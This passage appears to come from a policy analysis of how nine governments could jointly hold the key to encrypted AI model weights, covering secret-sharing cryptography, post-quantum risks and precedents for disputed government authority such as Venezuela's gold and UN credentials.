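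In the toy line example, suppose someone is selling a box that contains one share, and the investigator knows holder 3's share, which is 9. Given the 9, the box returns the key, 7. To identify the seller, the investigator then enters 10 instead and checks how much the output changes. If the box contains holder 1's share, the output changes by holder 3's coefficient, −1/2, or 6 modulo 13, so the box returns 0. If it contains holder 2's share, the coefficient is −2, or 11 modulo 13, so the box returns 5.

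Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem (2024) developed an efficient tracing method for Shamir's scheme in which shares are only twice as large as the secret. The extra storage would be trivial for founders. But public verification could interfere with tracing, because a box that tests each input against the dealer's commitments would identify the 10 as false and return no output.

Tracing also does not work against a full quorum, because six colluding founders can rebuild the weight key, which is the same 32 bytes whichever six produce it. A traceable scheme would make it riskier for one or two founders to sell shares to an outsider, but protection against larger plots would still depend on the choice of m.

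### Published shares can be attacked for decades

Shamir's shares are secure against unlimited computing power as long as they stay private. Publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS) lacks this guarantee because, as Schoenmakers explains, the guarantee requires a private channel from the dealer to each holder, and outsiders can't verify what passes through it. Anyone can save the values PVSS publishes and wait for a better attack.

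An attacker can break Schoenmakers' scheme by solving one discrete logarithm instead of breaking six shares. The commitment C₀ equals g^s, so its logarithm gives s, from which the attacker can compute G^s. In the toy example, the attacker finds that 49 is 16⁷ and computes 15⁷ = 42 without any holder's key. Finding the power that turns g into G would break every sharing that used the same pair. That power is 3 in the toy example, and 49³ is also 42. Raising m doesn't protect against such an attack, and neither does resharing, because the old record would still reveal the same weight key.

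A sufficiently large quantum computer could find these logarithms with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, notes that predictions of when or even whether such machines will exist vary widely. It adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) worries about adversaries who record messages now and decrypt them decades later, because it has secrets to protect for 75 years or more. Model weights probably need protection for less time, because a model that is exceptional today may be ordinary in five years, when an attacker would gain little by decrypting it. The founders should plan for longer if they are guarding a model because of a specific danger, such as detailed knowledge of weapons, that would not fade as other models improve.

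The risk may exist even without quantum computers. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected algorithms.

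The NSA advisory tells operators to look for a list of unapproved methods, which includes pairing-based cryptography and every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It still accepts RSA, an older system based on factoring, as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list would have appeared without any new attack.

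The founders do not need to know who is right. Curves of about 256 bits are a natural choice for PVSS because they are fast, but they would save only a few hundred bytes and some milliseconds. If Valsorda is right, publishing shares on such a curve could expose the weight key within years. A larger curve would reduce that risk but would still fail against a quantum computer. So would another discrete-logarithm scheme, such as the one Young and Yung describe in *A PVSS as Hard as Discrete Log and Shareholder Separability*.

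### Lattice-based shares and the results of November 2026

The leading post-quantum methods rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions in which certain points are hard to find. Some systems use *structured* lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes computation faster, while others use *unstructured* lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

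On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal version of its model Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice systems, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The attack applies to the type of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards for key exchange and digital signatures.

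The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an expert panel, examined the results before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel finds that the attack requires far more computation against those standards than the best earlier attacks. It would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The attack is important because it shows that enlarging the structured parts of these systems would increase security much more slowly than designers had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack, though it is unclear whether they will make any practical system easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the panel considers meaningful evidence for their security.

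Officials reached similar conclusions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery behind the NSA's warning was separate and involved algorithms in current use.

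Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vadim Lyubashevsky have already designed a PVSS scheme that encrypts shares with lattices. Algorand Foundation's *Practical Non-interactive Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing with Thousands of Parties* (2021) summarizes it. The scheme uses an unstructured-lattice system, so the new attack does not apply to it. The encrypted data is about 60 times as large as the shares with 100 holders, and about eight times as large with 1,000. The overhead is worse for small groups, but even if the encrypted data were a thousand times as large as the nine founders' 288 bytes of shares, it would take up less than 300 kilobytes.

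The scheme's compact proofs, called *bulletproofs*, still rely on discrete logarithms. The risk is limited, because someone who learned to compute discrete logarithms in 2035 could forge new proofs but could not use the old ones to recover the shares issued in 2027. The founders would have to replace the proof system before such an attack became practical. A break in the encryption would be worse, because they could never retrieve encrypted shares they had already published.

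The panel recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace. Only combining schemes protects data that adversaries have already copied. The founders could split the weight key into two random-looking parts, K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, and share K₁ with one PVSS scheme and K₂ with another, each with the same 6-of-9 threshold. An attacker would then have to break both schemes.

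They could also publish less. The dealer could hand over the shares in person and publish commitments of a different form, due to Torben Pedersen:

Eᵢ = g^f(i) · h^t(i)

Here t is a second random polynomial, and nobody knows what power of g gives h. For every possible share f(i), some value of t(i) would produce the same Eᵢ, so the commitment reveals nothing about the share even to someone with unlimited computing power. Each founder would sign a statement that its share matched the commitment, and could later prove that it had contributed the same share. Outsiders could no longer check the original shares themselves and would have to rely on the nine signatures. For nine governments that distrust one another, this seems a small loss compared with decades of exposure. The shares they send to the hardware would still need post-quantum encryption, because anyone can save the entries in a public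 log and try to decrypt them later.

### Does naming a state change what it does?

A public record is worth more if it makes founders less likely to withhold. Suppose the prospect of exposure cut each founder's chance of withholding from 10% to 5%. If the founders act independently, a 7-of-9 threshold would then fail on 0.84% of requests, about as often as 6-of-9 without a record, so the quorum could include one more founder at about the same failure rate.

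Nobody has tested how states that guard key shares respond to public exposure, and evidence from other fields is mixed. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) examined public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments often reduced some abuses after criticism while continuing or increasing others. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons 2015) found that the US State Department's annual reports on human trafficking made the countries they covered more likely to outlaw it. But the United States can also cut aid to countries with the worst ratings, so this result is partly evidence about sanctions.

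Cases of withheld consent are closer to custody, and in the best-known ones everyone knew who was holding out. Publicity did not stop Turkey and Hungary from delaying Sweden's entry into NATO, or Congress from delaying the IMF's reforms. It may have deterred other governments from doing the same, but nobody can count the delays it prevented. The founders should therefore choose a threshold using the rate of withholding they would expect without a log, and lower that estimate only if years of real requests justify it.

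Publicity can also encourage refusal. A government may want credit from its voters for withholding its share from a release they fear. A public log also lets a powerful state check whether a founder it has threatened withheld its share. Secret ballots protect voters by making such checks impossible. In the 2017 UN vote on Jerusalem, the American threat to note which countries opposed it was credible because the votes were public. The founders could reduce this risk by publishing only the number of valid shares and giving the contributors' names to a small tribunal of judges from several countries, which would disclose them only after finding a breach. This would protect a founder that contributed against a powerful state's wishes, as long as no judge told that state who had contributed.

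## Who controls a share when a government is contested

A public log can prove that a founder's share is missing, but it identifies the founder only by its registered key. If two governments claim to represent the same country, the log cannot show which had the right to use that key.

Most changes of government raise no doubt about who controls a share. The state continues, so a new government normally inherits the state's property and treaty obligations, even after a revolution. The other founders only need to confirm, as far as they can, that the outgoing officials have handed over the share and kept no copy.

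When two authorities claim to govern the same state, other governments have to choose which one to deal with, a choice called *recognition*. Each government makes this choice separately, and no world body can make it for all of them. *State succession* is a different question. It concerns which successor state takes over a state's rights when that state splits or ceases to exist.

Rival governments are unlikely but possible in the nine founding states. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly, which voted within hours to lift the declaration. If he had refused to accept the vote, the other founders might have received contradictory instructions from Seoul.

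### Afghanistan and Myanmar at the United Nations

Every year the UN General Assembly appoints a nine-member Credentials Committee to check who may represent each country. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and dismissed the country's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, after he denounced the coup. The Taliban took Kabul that August and soon nominated their own ambassador. In December the committee postponed both decisions, and the Assembly agreed. Under the Assembly's rules, a representative whose credentials are in dispute keeps the seat until the Assembly decides. Postponing therefore left the old governments' diplomats in place, and the committee kept postponing for years.

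In September 2026, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat of the fallen republic, still represented Afghanistan at the UN. He did not address the General Assembly that month, so Afghanistan went without a speech there for the sixth year in a row, according to *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026).

Myanmar's military-backed government said the same month that Kyaw Moe Tun held his office illegitimately, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar regime says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). The committee that considered his case included China, Russia and the United States, according to Khin Ohmar's *U Kyaw Moe Tun must remain Myanmar’s Permanent Representative* (2026). He kept his UN seat in December. Burma Campaign UK welcomed this as a rejection of the military in *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), but conceded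 that the seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes.

The military did represent Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, which ruled on November 19, 2026 that the country had committed genocide against the Rohingya. So two United Nations organs were dealing with different authorities for the same state. If a custody treaty had required the founders to follow "the UN", they still would not have known whose share to accept.

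Copying the Assembly's default would leave the right to contribute a country's share with the officials who held that right before a coup, but this would help only if they still had the share. An ambassador in New York can keep a seat without controlling anything at home. If the share is in a vault in the capital, however, whoever controls the vault has it.

### Venezuela's gold and its IMF reserves

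In 2019 the United Kingdom recognized Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's opposition-controlled National Assembly, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Each man appointed a board for the central bank, and both boards claimed about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts must accept the UK government's statement of whom it recognizes. Guaidó's board won again in the lower courts in 2022 and 2023, but it never received the gold. The opposition had abolished Guaidó's interim presidency before the last of these rulings.

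US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. In September the *Financial Times* reported that her government and the opposition were close to a deal to move Venezuela's disputed gold reserves to New York, where the government could borrow against them but not sell them immediately. The Bank of England replied that it could not act without a further court order on who had authority over the account. Both statements appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*.

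On December 7 the two sides announced that they recognized the central bank board in Caracas as the only legitimate authority over the gold. They had formally notified the British court, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga* (2026). They want to spend the gold on recovery from two earthquakes that struck on June 24, according to Xinhua's *Reino Unido aborda con mesa de diálogo venezolano devolución de oro retenido* (2026). By the December announcement, the freeze had outlasted both original claimants, and the agreement had still not released the gold.

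The IMF relies on its members rather than a court, and deals with a government once members with more than half of the total voting power recognize it or deal with it themselves (IMF, 2026). The Fund paused its dealings with Venezuela in March 2019 and resumed them on April 16, 2026, which gave Rodríguez's government access to about $4.9 billion in reserves. The World Bank (2026) followed the IMF's poll the same day. By late July the government had drawn $346 million for people affected by the earthquakes, according to *Presidenta encargada de Venezuela se reúne en Caracas con misión técnica* (2026).

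Lopez (2026) contrasts the two procedures in *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule*. The same government could use its reserves in Washington in April but not its gold in London in December. The IMF's method was not free of politics, however. The Washington Examiner's *IMF resumes relations with Venezuelan authorities for first time since 2019* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had pressed the Fund to resume relations.

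The IMF announced on August 18, 2021, within days of the Taliban's victory, that it had suspended Afghanistan's access to its resources. The US Treasury had been pressing to keep about $455 million in new reserves from the Taliban (BusinessLIVE (2021)). Afghanistan would still receive the reserves but could not use them, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2026 the IMF's country page still used the fallen republic's name and listed its last country report as December 2019. The suspension is the closest parallel to a frozen key share. However, the IMF keeps the accounts and can refuse a transfer, whereas a state that has a key share can use it with any willing partners.

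### Nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its strategic nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In Minsk on December 30, the four states and their neighbors signed an agreement that the Russian president could decide to use the weapons only with the consent of the other three leaders. On paper, this was a four-of-four rule. But Mikhail Gorbachev had handed control of the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin five days earlier, so Russia had the technical means to launch without the others' consent. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory but no codes to launch them.

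The four states and the United States settled the question by negotiation. In May 1992 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to give up the weapons. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996. Ukraine received compensation and, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, a promise from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. If the other founders asked a state to surrender its share in return for assurances, that state would have reason to refuse.

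Russia also took over the Soviet seat at the UN, through a letter from Yeltsin that no member formally challenged. But when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the Czech Republic and Slovakia both applied as new members. A custody treaty could adopt either approach. If Scotland left the United Kingdom, for instance, the remaining state could keep the British share, or the share could lapse until the other founders issued a new one. The founders would do well to settle this while no member is close to splitting, because once a split is likely, each option favors a known party.

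Russia could count the warheads as they arrived. Nobody can count the copies of a 32-byte share that a departing government has made.

### Frozen shares and copied shares

Suppose a coup divides the government of one of the nine founding states, and the other eight stop accepting its share. The threshold is still six, so six of the remaining eight must contribute. Any three of them can now block a request, whereas previously it took four.

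A treaty can forbid the use of a share but cannot disable it. The deposed government and the new one may each have a copy. Two copies of a Shamir share are the same point on the same curve, so they count only once toward the threshold, but plotters could get the share from either government. If each government independently has a 5% chance of joining an improper attempt, the chance that at least one would join is 9.75%.

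The table uses the earlier probabilities for the other eight founders, 5% for collusion and 10% for withholding, and assumes that everyone decides independently.

| Disputed share | Refusals needed to block | Improper attempt succeeds | Authorized request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dispute | 4 | 1.2 in a million | 0.83% |
| Frozen, with no usable copy | 3 | 0.4 in a million | 3.8% |
| Frozen, but both rivals have copies | 3 | 1.9 in a million | 3.8% |
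| One rival recognized, both have copies | 4 | 1.9 in a million | 0.83% |

Freezing a share that both rivals have copied makes the quorum worse, because the share no longer counts toward lawful requests but colluders can still use it.

A 5% chance of joining an improper attempt is probably too low for a faction fighting for survival, which might trade the share for money, weapons or recognition. If there is a 50% chance that one of the rivals would join, an improper attempt succeeds 7.9 times in a million. The danger is much greater if the Five Eyes act as a unit and need only one more share. If there is a 1% chance that they collude and the disputed state is one of the other four founders, the dispute raises the chance of an improper release from 0.19% to 0.57%.

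If the founders control the model with signed orders, rival governments that each hold a copy of their state's signing key can issue conflicting orders in its name. The other founders then have to treat that state as a hostile member. A quorum of six can tolerate two hostile members without letting conflicting orders both pass, and this state counts as one of them.

### Replacing shares without changing the key

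The founders can make a copied share useless by changing everyone else's. Shamir had advised reissuing shares regularly, and *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, 1995) describes how the holders can do so without a dealer.

The toy key of 7 shows how. The line was f(x) = 7 + 5x modulo 13, with shares of 12, 4 and 9. Each holder picks a random line that passes through zero and sends every holder the value at that holder's position. Suppose the three lines are 2x, 3x and 4x, which add up to 9x. Each holder adds the values it has received to its old share. The shares now lie on

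7 + 5x + 9x = 7 + 14x = 7 + x (mod 13)

so they are 8, 9 and 10. Any two of them still give 7, and nobody has had to rebuild the key. An old share does not work with a new one. Holder 1's old 12 and holder 2's new 9 give a key of 2.

For a threshold of m, the holders use random polynomials of degree m − 1 instead of lines. They also publish commitments like those in Feldman's scheme, so everyone can check that each polynomial is zero at x = 0. A polynomial with any other value there would change the shared key, and the holders could no longer decrypt the weights.

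After a coup, the other eight founders could run this procedure among themselves and send nothing to the disputed state. They would not have to agree on which rival was legitimate or find out how many copies existed. But they would be left with a 6-of-8 threshold and weaker access.

Bringing in a new holder, or changing the threshold, takes a more general method, which Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia described in 1997:

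1. At least m old holders agree on the new holders and a new threshold, m′.
2. Each of these old holders treats its own share f(i) as a secret. It picks a random polynomial gᵢ of degree m′ − 1 with gᵢ(0) = f(i), and sends gᵢ(j) to each new holder j.
3. Each new holder combines what it receives into F(j) = Σᵢ λᵢ · gᵢ(j), where the λᵢ are the coefficients from Shamir's formula.
4. The old holders delete their shares.

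The new shares lie on a polynomial F, and F(0) = Σᵢ λᵢ · f(i), which is the original key.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 want to replace holder 2 with a new holder at position 4. Holder 1 uses the line 12 + 2x and holder 3 uses the line 9 + x. Their coefficients are 8 and 6, so the new line is 8(12 + 2x) + 6(9 + x), which equals 7 + 9x modulo 13. Holders 1, 3 and 4 receive the new shares 3, 8 and 4, and any two of them can recover the secret, 7.

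A dishonest old holder could send pieces of a false share and ruin the new set. Theodore Wong, Chenxi Wang and Jeannette Wing added a check against this in 2002. CHURP, a 2019 design by Deepak Maram and colleagues for groups whose membership changes often, raises the threshold while the shares are moving. Otherwise, hostile members of the old and new groups could together recover the key, even if neither group had enough of them to do so alone.

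The founders could use the same method to move from 6-of-8 to 5-of-8. Blocking would again take four refusals, and the chance of a failed request would fall from 3.8% to 0.50%. The chance of an improper release would rise to 15 in a million.

### Old shares that nobody deletes

Resharing creates a new set of shares, but the old set still works. In the toy example, the old shares of 12 and 4 still give a key of 7. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the old set stops working only when every copy of at least four of its nine shares is gone. The rivals will presumably keep theirs, so at least four of the other eight founders have to delete every copy of their old shares, including backups.

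No founder can prove that it has destroyed every copy of its old share. It can film the destruction of a device or let inspectors examine one, but a copy may be in another building. If each of the eight founders had a 50% chance of keeping a forgotten or deliberate backup, there would be a 36% chance that five or more old shares survived, which is enough to unlock the weights when combined with the disputed share. If each founder's chance of keeping a backup were 20%, the chance that five or more survived would be about 1%.

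Secure hardware that stores the whole weight key and accepts only signed orders avoids this difficulty. The founders can remove the disputed state's signing key from the hardware's list, and the hardware will then reject orders signed with any copy of that key, though this protection depends on how secure the hardware is.

Resharing also requires at least six founders to cooperate, and the dispute has already removed one, so any three of the other eight can block it. If the treaty requires seven founders to replace a holder, as an earlier section suggested, two can block it. Those founders may be allies of the rival governments. For example, if the divided state belonged to the Five Eyes, its four partners could stop the others from replacing it. The founders should therefore reshare after the first loss, while they still have a quorum.

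### Treaty rules for a disputed share

The simplest rule suspends a founder automatically after a coup. Regional organizations can act quickly on such a rule: the African Union suspended Gabon one day after the army took power there in August 2023, then readmitted it in 2025 after the coup leader had won an election. Suspension would keep a coup government from using its share to bargain over lawful requests, but the government could still sell the share. Someone also has to decide whether a coup has taken place. If a second claimant were enough to trigger suspension, a hostile founder could get a rival suspended by financing a government in exile. Two suspensions would let any two of the remaining seven founders block a request, and four would leave too few founders to approve any request. The treaty should limit automatic suspension to one founder and end it after a few weeks unless a court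 or a vote confirms it.

A neutral custodian could hold the disputed state's share until the dispute is over. The Bank of England was not neutral in this sense, because its own government had recognized one of the claimants and British courts had to follow that choice. A court in a country outside the arrangement would be a better candidate. A coup government is unlikely to hand over its share, but the other founders could issue the custodian a new one by resharing once the dispute had begun. This avoids having the custodian keep spare copies of all nine shares in advance, which would let it unlock the weights alone.

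The custodian also needs instructions on when to contribute the share. If it always refuses, the share is effectively frozen. If it contributes whenever five of the other eight founders do, only 0.50% of requests fail, but five founders can then approve a request that used to need six. That rule would give the Five Eyes a reason to call any other founder's government illegitimate. A safer instruction is to contribute to short sessions on secure hardware but never to a release of the weights.

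A founder can reduce the risk before any dispute by splitting its own share among its institutions, using the nested method described earlier. Suppose South Korea had required any two of its president, National Assembly and Constitutional Court. In December 2024, the president alone could not have used the share or withheld it. Foreign rivals cannot abuse this rule because they have no part in it. It is weaker against a coup that captures several institutions, or when one institution has already captured another. Venezuela's supreme court sided with Maduro against the Assembly in 2019, so a two-of-three rule would have left the share with Maduro. Institutions can also be slow. If each independently failed to respond to 10% of requests, the share would be missing from 2.8% of requests under a two-of-three rule and 27% if all three had to agree.

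The last option is a vote of the other holders, as at the IMF. The holders can distinguish a coup from an ordinary change of government, and they can accept a new government that has plainly taken control. A simple majority, five of the other eight founders, would be risky if the disputed state were outside the Five Eyes. The five partners could then choose which claimant received the state's share, and in return that claimant could provide the sixth share they needed to release the weights.

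Requiring six of the eight votes closes this route, since any six founders can already unlock the weights. It also lets three founders block a member's expulsion under the treaty, though the treaty cannot physically stop six founders from resharing the key among themselves.

A six-vote rule may leave a dispute unresolved for years, as happened with Venezuela at the IMF even though the IMF required a smaller majority. The founders could therefore use the custodian in the meantime and reserve the vote for deciding which claimant receives a permanent share. That would preserve some access to the model during a long dispute without requiring a quick decision on recognition.
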